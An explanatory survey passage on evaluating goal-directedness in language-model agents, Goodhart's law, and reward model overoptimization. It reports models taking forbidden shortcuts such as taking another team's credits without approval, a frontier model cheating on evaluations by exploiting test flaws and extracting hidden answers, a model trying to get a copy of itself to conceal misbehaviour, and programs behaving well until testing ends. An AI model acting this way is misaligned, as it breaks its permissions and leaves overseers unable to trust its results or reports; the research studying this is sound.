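The two sides partly agree. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and treat it as a measure of the evidence those variables provide. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. An analyst who asks whether a recommender will inflame readers can accept these limits, because she chose the variable she cares about and the system's behaviour can prove her prediction wrong.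 She could not check a claim to have found the system's one true goal in this way.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle what its goals are. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result counts against reading goals from raw weights across many networks, but not against studying a single network's internal activity.

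### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) take this second approach in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard and agree that behaviour alone is not enough to establish goal-directedness. They study a language-model agent, which is a system directed by a trained language model, here OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The agent sees a whole grid as text and has to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from fully open to mazes.

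The agent's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. An exactly optimal policy is therefore a poor model of this agent on hard grids, but the agent's performance declines in a regular way.

Some of the agent's errors followed a pattern. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. If the utility is reaching the goal square, no causal path to utility runs through having the key, so the agent cannot gain by taking it. This result is correct, but it doesn't rule out the agent taking the key anyway. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned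 in training to associate keys with progress in games. This explanation resembles the case of the video-seeking recommender, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The researchers also trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified roughly 70% to 75% of cells correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. The researchers then compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed grid. Averaged across conditions, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

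Some of that agreement must be due to chance, since on an open grid two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal. Altering the internal activity in a single layer also did not change the agent's moves, so the researchers have not shown that the agent uses the map the probe found. They can say how well the agent pursues a goal relative to its apparent beliefs, but they supplied that goal themselves in the prompt.

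The study separates two ways an incentive analysis can mispredict an agent. The agent may pursue the expected goal with mistaken beliefs about its surroundings, or it may be drawn to something other than that goal. An analyst could account for the mistaken beliefs by drawing the diagram to match them. But no diagram with the goal square as its only utility would have led her to expect the detours to the key.

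### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) test incentives more directly in *Instrumental Choices*. Their benchmark concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, help with almost any goal. It contains seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval.

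Each task comes in eight versions. In the baseline, the rules forbid the shortcut and the official procedure works. Ten models attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

| Change to the task | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked, against baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted, against baseline | +6.2 |
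| Rules vague, against baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical, against baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless, against permitted and useful | −7.6 |

The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts comes closest to deleting an arrow from a causal diagram. The rules permit the shortcut in both versions, but it helps complete the task in only one. Calculated from the reported differences, the models took the shortcut in 17 of 210 runs when it helped and in one of 210 when it didn't. They behaved much as an analyst would predict from the graph, and were much less drawn to the useless shortcut than GPT-OSS-20B was to the useless key.

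The graph was less useful for predicting how often models would act on an incentive. With the official procedure blocked, the shortcut was the only way to finish, so an agent whose sole utility was finishing would always have taken it. The models took it in 37 of 210 runs. When scaling down the cloud services still left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A modeller could add obedience to the rules as a second utility, but would need to know its weight for each model, which the graph doesn't include.

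The zero effect of critical stakes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the official procedure still worked in those versions and higher stakes gave the models little extra reason to break the rules. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the effect of blocking the procedure depends on whether the model was able to get round the block in those particular tasks. They also note that the benchmark records behaviour, not latent goals.

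The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. All ten models faced the same tasks, so a diagram of the tasks cannot explain the difference. Small changes in wording also affected the rates. A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. They took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when reminded of the policy, although the shortcut was still the only way to finish.

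## Four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimized

Incentive analysis takes the agent's utility as given. In the recommender example, the utility is clicks. The designers also want posts that suit the reader's interests, but they reward clicks because they can count them. Clicks are therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimizes in place of the goal that matters.

Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that several central banks tried in the early 1970s to control inflation by targeting proxies that had a stable relationship to it. In most cases the relationship broke down. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart generalized this into a law that people now usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

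*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides proxy failures by mechanism into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial types. In its basic model, a regulator cannot act on the goal G directly and sees only a proxy M. She keeps the options that score at least c on M, and a higher c means stronger optimization.

### Regressional Goodhart

Demski and Garrabrant give the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the chosen players will predictably be less able than the general trend would suggest. An option with a very high proxy score probably has both a high goal value and an error that raises its score.

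Suppose a coach ranks candidates by a trial game instead, and the score M is ability G plus luck X. Let G and X be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances a and b. To predict ability from the score, look for the number k that makes G − kM uncorrelated with M. The covariance of the two is a − k(a + b), which is zero when k = a/(a + b). Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the score carries no information about G − kM, and its mean stays at 0 whatever the score. Hence

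E[G | M = m] = m × a/(a + b).

The expected value of the goal is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, the expected ability for a score of 4 is 2.

A score of 6 predicts 3, so the coach should still pick the highest scorer. The table shows what happens as he tries out more candidates, with both variances equal to 1.

| Candidates | Top scorer's expected score | Top scorer's expected ability | Expected ability of the best candidate |
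|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Harder optimization keeps raising the ability of the player he gets, but only half as fast as the scores suggest.

Demski and Garrabrant's remedy is to replace each score with a Bayes estimate, the expected value of the goal given that score. Here this halves every score, so it corrects the coach's expectations without changing his choice. It can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with a luck variance of 1 gives an estimate of 2, while a score of 3 with a luck variance of 0.25 gives 2.4. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such estimates are often too hard to compute, and that they can be trusted only if the assumed probabilities allow for the way the world really is.

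### Extremal Goodhart

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which people observed the proxy and the goal together. Suppose a farmer has tried up to three bags of fertiliser per acre, and x bags add x − x²/20 tonnes to the harvest. One bag adds 0.95 tonnes, two add 1.8 and three add 2.55, so "a bit under a tonne per bag" fits his records well. If he uses that rule as his proxy and spreads 20 bags, he gains nothing. Ten bags, the best amount, would have added 5 tonnes.

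Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the same curve holds everywhere and the error comes from the farmer's approximation. They distinguish it from a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for.

One remedy is to optimize less. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, keeps the top fraction f by proxy score, and picks one of those at random. If the proxy's average error over the trusted actions is at most c, then the proxy overrates the chosen action by at most c/f on average, because in the worst case all of the error falls on the actions that were kept. With c = 0.1, this bound is 1 when the quantilizer keeps the top 10% of actions and 10 when it keeps the top 1%. Demski and Garrabrant point out that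 people still have to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c.

### Causal Goodhart

In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the system to raise the proxy, and the intervention bypasses the goal or changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, so picking the days with the most umbrellas will find rainy days, but handing out umbrellas will not make it rain.

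Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places to intervene. A teacher who drills general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of two test scores, which makes each score a weaker predictor of the other. A regulator can also act on a variable that lies between the goal and the metric, or on the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. These failures can occur even when the regulator's model is correct. Someone may understand perfectly how wind speed varies across a region and still find that the windmills she builds there have slowed the wind.

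The remedy is to work out what an intervention would do before making it, for instance with a causal diagram. The recommender redesign that removed the path from changed opinions to reward was an attempt to do this.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own aims. Suppose a city scores bids for a contract by adding merit and polish. A contractor who knows this polishes only the bids that would earn him the most. Polish then correlates with his profit, so when the city chooses high-scoring bids, it also selects for his profit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form adversarial misalignment, and in it the city has offered him no reward for high scores as such.

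They use "cobra effect" for cases where the regulator does reward performance on the metric. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Thomas and Uminsky describe a documented case from England, where the health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s and some hospitals responded by leaving patients in queues of ambulances or cancelling operations to free staff. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been.

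Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics at once, because it is harder to game them all. They also recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts from the people affected. Either approach would have helped expose the hospitals, but a determined adversary can study several metrics too. Demski and Garrabrant offer no general remedy.

### When errors have heavy tails

The conclusion that the coach should always take the top scorer depends on the normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the model M = G + error, with the error independent of the goal, and vary the distributions. They study how the correlation between goal and score within the top-scoring fraction α of options changes as α shrinks. They call the Goodhart effect weak if this correlation approaches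 zero and strong if it becomes negative.

When the goal and the error are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the goal and the score have an overall correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation implies that the score remains a good guide until selection is stricter than about one option in 50 billion.

Now suppose the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. The overall correlation is about 0.94. When an exponential error exceeds a given level, it does so by 0.1 on average, whatever the level. Options that score above 1 therefore exceed 1 by 0.1 on average, whether their goal value is 0.2 or 0.9, and their exact scores give no further information about the goal. About 10% of options score above 1. Their expected goal value is 0.90, and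 it stays the same however much higher the regulator sets the threshold.

Power-law errors have heavier tails and do more damage. Suppose the error is at least 0.1 and its probability density falls with the fourth power of its size. Once such an error exceeds some level, its expected size is one and a half times that level, so the expected excess grows with the level. An option with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 2 to pass a threshold of 2, and its expected score if it passes is 3. An option with a goal value of 1 needs an error of only 1, and its expected score if it passes is 2.5. Among the options that pass, higher scores are now associated with lower goal values.

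The expected goal is 0.92 for the top 5% of options. For the top one in 2,700 it is 0.67, and for the top one in 89,000 it is 0.56. In the limit it returns to 0.5, the average for options chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the overall correlation is ρ, choosing a top fraction smaller than √(ρ<sup>−2</sup> − 1) can be counterproductive. For ρ = 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. The rule is rough. In the exponential example, a regulator following it would stop at the top 35%, although the expected goal keeps rising until the top 10%. The rule also fails when the goal has the heavier tail. If both the goal and the error follow power laws and the error's tail is sufficiently thinner, an extreme score usually reflects an extreme goal value, and the correlation approaches 1.

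### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a strong assumption for a recommender, since the posts that attract clicks beyond their merit may be the ones that serve readers worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. For normal variables with covariance c between goal and error, the expected goal for options above a high threshold m becomes approximately

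m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a goal variance of 2 and an error variance of 1, the predicted goal value at a threshold of 4 is about 2.67 if the two are independent, 2.5 if c = 0.5, and 3 if c = −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the goal still rises without limit if its variance exceeds the error's. The formula gives the same result whenever a + c > 0, which means that the proxy correlates positively with the goal before optimization. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the proxy lowers the goal, but the proxy was already misleading before anyone optimized it.

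If the error has a heavy tail and depends on the goal, selecting for a high proxy score can be disastrous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, the goal is never below 0, and very large errors occur mainly where it is close to 0. Selecting for a high score therefore selects for large errors, and so for a goal near its minimum. If the error is at least 1 and its density falls with the cube of its size, the expected goal when the score exceeds a high threshold m is about 1/m², or 0.01 for a threshold of 10. A thinner tail makes the result worse in this example, lowering the expected goal to 0.001 if the density falls with the fourth power. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case where the goal has no minimum and its expected value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

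The two papers use their terms differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi classify cases by what happens to the expected goal, and add the term "benign" for cases where the correlation vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum.

| Goal and error | Expected goal as selection tightens | El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition | Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | keeps rising | weak | benign |
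| Uniform goal, independent exponential error | levels off | weak | weak |
| Uniform goal, independent power-law error | rises, then falls back to the average | strong | weak |
| Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low | falls to its minimum | strong | strong |

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "benign" in yet another way, for a goal with a heavier tail than the error. A reader has to check how each source defines these labels.

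Mathematical examples cannot show how common such errors are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave that question to empirical work. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran a small simulation of a recommender whose users gradually come to want what it shows them. The designers' measure overstates tenfold how firmly users hold on to their own tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but only 986 on the goal, while the best available score on the goal was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that the algorithm with the best measure can do badly on the goal even when the two are highly correlated across all the candidates.

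### How well the categories divide the cases

The simulation also shows that one failure can belong to two categories. It is extremal because a wrong constant in the measure matters most for the algorithms that score best on it, so the designers should estimate the constant better or choose a less extreme algorithm. It is also causal because the recommendations change the tastes they should serve, so the designers should stop rewarding the system for satisfying tastes it has created.

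Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the forms often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant say that a machine that takes control of its own reward signal could count as extremal or causal, or as "a fifth" type.

Heavy tails also make regressional and extremal Goodhart harder to tell apart. In the power-law example, the error behaves the same way for every option, so the mechanism is regressional. Yet the proxy works under mild selection and misleads under strong selection, as people expect from extremal Goodhart. An analyst who knows that a failure is regressional therefore can't conclude from that alone whether further optimization is safe.

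Some researchers also apply the labels loosely. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) concerns AI assistants that promise to read files one at a time but may then process them in a batch. Nine raters who saw only the text could not reliably tell which had happened. The paper classes its theorem about such cases as regressional because the correlation between reward and utility breaks at the optimum. But a promise that earns a good rating without the promised behaviour looks more like causal Goodhart, since it raises the metric without advancing the goal.

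A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that regressional Goodhart isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. If taller players are better on average at every height, then height is as good a measure among the tallest players as anywhere else, and the coach's only problem is that the measure is imperfect. This objection is largely right when the noise is normally distributed. The same line predicts a true value of 2 from a score of 4 and 3 from a score of 6, and only the correlation within the selected group declines. The objection fails for power-law errors, where the relationship between score and true value reverses.

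Garrabrant proposed "at least" four categories, and they don't cover every way a metric can go wrong. A proxy that was negatively related to the goal from the start falls outside the definition, because no relationship collapses. In *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, Mateusz proposes an alternative that he claims is complete. It sorts failures by what the optimizer got wrong about the causal diagram: its arrows, the functions attached to them, or the distribution of the random terms. Causal Goodhart becomes an error about arrows and extremal Goodhart an error about functions. The scheme is tidier, but it treats every failure as a mistaken belief. The coach made no mistake about luck or ability, but he would still sometimes have picked the wrong player because he could see only the score.

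### What each category assumes about the optimizer

Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection by score. The selector can be a coach, a training algorithm or a spreadsheet that sorts a column, and it needs no beliefs, plans or optimal policy. Predicting what a system will do from a causal influence diagram requires much stronger assumptions about the agent. However, analysing these two failures requires knowing how goal and error are distributed, especially at the extremes, where observations are usually scarce. Causal Goodhart also requires an optimizer whose actions change the system, but the optimizer need not understand or intend the change.

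Only adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different aims. It is the only category the taxonomy defines by who causes the failure, because the adversary works through one of the other three mechanisms. A contractor who polishes profitable bids makes the error in the city's score less accidental, and a cobra breeder manipulates the metric. One of the taxonomy's authors similarly wrote in reply to the forum post that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

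The other agent need not exist before the optimization begins. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a rich enough space of programs will include some that pursue adversarial strategies, and that such a program has reason to behave well until testing is over. They expect this only at high levels of optimization, after the other three forms have appeared. That order doesn't hold when the adversaries are people, since the hospitals only had to know the target and track the time. But it is plausible when the search itself has to produce the adversary, because a simple search, such as sorting a thousand candidates by height, won't produce a program with its own plans.

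## Measurements of what happens when a proxy is over-optimized

The four categories describe how a proxy can fail, but they don't predict how far anyone can optimize a particular proxy before the goal suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models. Their proxies were reward models, networks that learn from comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues use "overoptimization" to mean the point at which higher scores start to come with worse responses.

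### A model in place of the judges

Checking whether people really prefer the optimized responses would take a very large number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. This let them optimize against a proxy and score the results with the gold model as often as they liked.

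The experiments used two optimization methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself so that its responses score higher.

One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picked a response about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a response about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and a clear trend appears only in averages over many questions.

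To compare amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, which measures how far a policy π has moved from its starting policy π<sub>0</sub>:

KL = Σ<sub>y</sub> π(y) log(π(y)/π<sub>0</sub>(y)),

where y ranges over the possible responses. For example, if a policy answers "yes" half the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37.

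For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. If u is the share of responses with a lower proxy score than a given response, taking the best of n multiplies that response's probability by nu<sup>n−1</sup>. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen responses. The formula is exact only if two responses never tie, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as a bound.

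### The fitted curves

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these two curves fit the average gold score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The starting policy scores 0 by definition.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the peak is at d = 2.5 and the gold score there is 1.25. The KL divergence at the peak is 2.5² = 6.25, so log n is about 7.25 and n is about 1,400.

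| Samples n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

The first ten samples give 72% of the possible gain. Past the peak, quality falls slowly as the number of samples grows, because each further unit of divergence takes nearly three times as many.

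The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where the gold score is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak score is 1.79 at d = 4.48. The formula can't hold close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the responses and to make them worse, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimization across methods.

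Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, then used it to correctly predict the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the size of the proxy increased. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a policy near its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

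All these models belonged to the GPT-3 series, which is now several generations old. The design also leaves out a second source of error, the difference between the labels people give and what they want.

### From coefficients to categories

Gao and colleagues interpret their coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. With independent normal noise alone, as in the coach's case, the gold score would keep rising in proportion to the proxy score. The proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d, so they measure regressional Goodhart as the difference between that line's slope and α. They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of β, because optimization moves the policy towards responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

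In the invented example, suppose the proxy score rises by 1.3 for each unit of d. When the gold score peaks at 1.25, at d = 2.5, the proxy score is 3.25. The difference of 2 is the sum of a regressional part, (1.3 − 1) × 2.5 = 0.75, and an extremal part, 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25.

This division is an interpretation, because no experiment removed one source of error and left the other in place. Gao and colleagues say that the falling gold score could also come from noise that violates their assumptions, as in the power-law example of the previous section.

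The other two categories, causal and adversarial Goodhart, have no coefficient. Gao and colleagues say that causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. For example, if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a proxy may learn to reward length, and the policy may then write longer answers that are no better. The curve would show only the proxy score rising faster than the gold score, as it would with noise. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart to appear, because their models were not powerful enough to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that were.

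### Rare responses with enormous scores

Developers use the KL penalty to keep a policy close to its starting point, hoping to limit how much it can exploit the proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that staying close does not ensure this if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In that case, for any target proxy score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

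The proof works by shifting a little probability onto extreme responses. Suppose scores above t have probability 1/t³ under the starting policy and 10/t under a new one. Scores above t average 1.5t, so the average reward rises by about 15, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.15 for t = 1,000 and 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. If the scores had a standard normal distribution, the KL divergence for a similar shift would be about 5,000 at t = 1,000 and five million at t = 1,000,000.

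If the heavy tail comes from the proxy's errors and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy gets an enormous reward while being hardly more useful than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility is light-tailed but unbounded, loosening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy arbitrarily useful.

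The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary RLHF. They also measured the tails of two open reward models. Scores looked roughly normal when a model based on Pythia 1.4B rated random text and when Starling 7B-alpha rated text written by a chat model, but Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text that Starling would overrate found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so a heavy tail could still exist.

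These measurements do not explain Gao and colleagues' curves, because light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on utility. One of their counterexamples shows how this could make the score fall without heavy tails. Suppose utility has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except for responses with a utility between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score at least 1 on the proxy have an expected utility of 0.74. For responses that score at least 3, it is only 0.34, because nearly all of them have a utility between −1 and 1 and a large positive error.

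So the decline might come from unfamiliar responses, heavy tails or errors that depend on utility, and we can't tell which from the curve alone. Kwa and colleagues also consider heavy tails possible, since OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Later work has looked for a better penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives a larger penalty for boosting very rare responses, and proves that the reward is then bounded for a broad class of tails. The bound doesn't ensure that utility rises. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the tail separately for each prompt. Under this model, the same amount of optimization could be safe for one prompt and harmful for another.

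### More labels and better judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons M behind the proxy. In their model, rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. They prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain more than

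σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With σ = 1 and an invented p of 1%, the gain is at most 2.26 for 600 comparisons and 4.17 for 300,000. Doubling the comparisons again to 600,000 raises the limit only to 4.33. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence can't raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They selected and reweighted sampled responses but trained no policies. The best gold score reached with each proxy followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain log M fit the smallest proxy almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, and the data could not distinguish the two forms. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit significantly better.

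The theory predicts a plateau, not the decline that Gao and colleagues found, because the proxy in the proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. This is the Bayes estimate that Demski and Garrabrant recommend for countering regressional Goodhart. Its average score for the chosen responses always equals their average gold reward, so optimizing it cannot lower that average. A trained reward model's average score may not equal the average gold reward, so optimizing it can lower the gold reward.

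A more accurate proxy isn't necessarily safer to optimize. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some language models to write out their reasoning before judging pairs of stories, and others to answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher gold ratings. One policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while its counterpart trained with a direct judge peaked at 961.

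A judge's accuracy on a fixed set doesn't show where it makes mistakes, and training can lead a policy towards those mistakes. An extremal failure would produce this, but Raychev and colleagues did not test for one. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a limited check with another gold judge was inconclusive.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In the curves so far, the gold score rises before it falls, but *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) reports a case where it hardly moved. Sahoo and Shenk trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

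The true reward line stayed nearly flat even though the share of 320 test questions the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because it stopped giving answers. Before training, 90% of its responses contained an answer in the required form, compared with 10.9% afterwards. The true reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that is right about half the time scores nearly the same as one that never answers. Before training, 55.6% of the answers were right, so the average reward was 0.9 × (0.556 − 0.444) = 0.10. Afterwards, 65.7% were right, but the model answered so rarely that the average was 0.109 × (0.657 − 0.343) = 0.03.

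The answer may have been cut off as responses grew to fill the length limit, rather than left out because the model had learned to avoid committing itself. Responses could be at most 256 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the proxy rewarded responses longer than that, and the answer had to come last. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would show which explanation is right. They also ran the training only once.

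The case looks like causal Goodhart, since adding citations and jargon raises the score without making an answer correct. But this proxy may fall outside the taxonomy, because it may never have tracked the goal. Before training, responses with more of these features were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct. The study shows how completely a model can satisfy a bad measure, but provides little evidence about how a good measure stops tracking the goal.

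### When the model works on the score itself

Gao and colleagues' reason for leaving out adversarial Goodhart no longer holds for frontier models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In some cases it extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

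| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The test score is meant as a proxy for ability at software work, but the estimate here varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the evaluators treat one kind of behaviour.

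The cheating METR measured is adversarial in the sense Gao and colleagues meant, since the model actively manipulates the proxy. METR measured one finished model and did not vary how hard it was optimized, so the result is not an overoptimization curve. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

A manipulated score also undermines the gold-and-proxy design, which needs a gold measurement that the policy cannot influence. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI caught and reported such behaviour, but says that if future models misbehave much less, it may be because they have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve the post under its agreement with METR, though METR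 says the review did not change its conclusions.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) survey such failures and sort them by what the model exploits, from surface features such as length to the judge and the test environment. They expect more capable models to move from exploiting surface features towards exploiting the judge and the environment. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant expect adversarial failures to appear last.

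### Experiments that would separate the categories

Regressional Goodhart has the firmest mathematical basis, but none of these experiments isolates it in a reward model. An experiment could do so by training two proxies on separate sets of labels, choosing responses with the first and rescoring them with the second. If the first proxy overrates the chosen responses because of independent noise, the excess will disappear on rescoring. If both proxies overrate the same responses, the error is systematic, and the cause must be one of the other three types of Goodhart effect.

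For extremal Goodhart, researchers have measured the decline it is supposed to explain, many times over, but not the cause. Gao and colleagues' own analysis suggests a test. If developers collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy k times along the way, the predicted gold score under reinforcement learning becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

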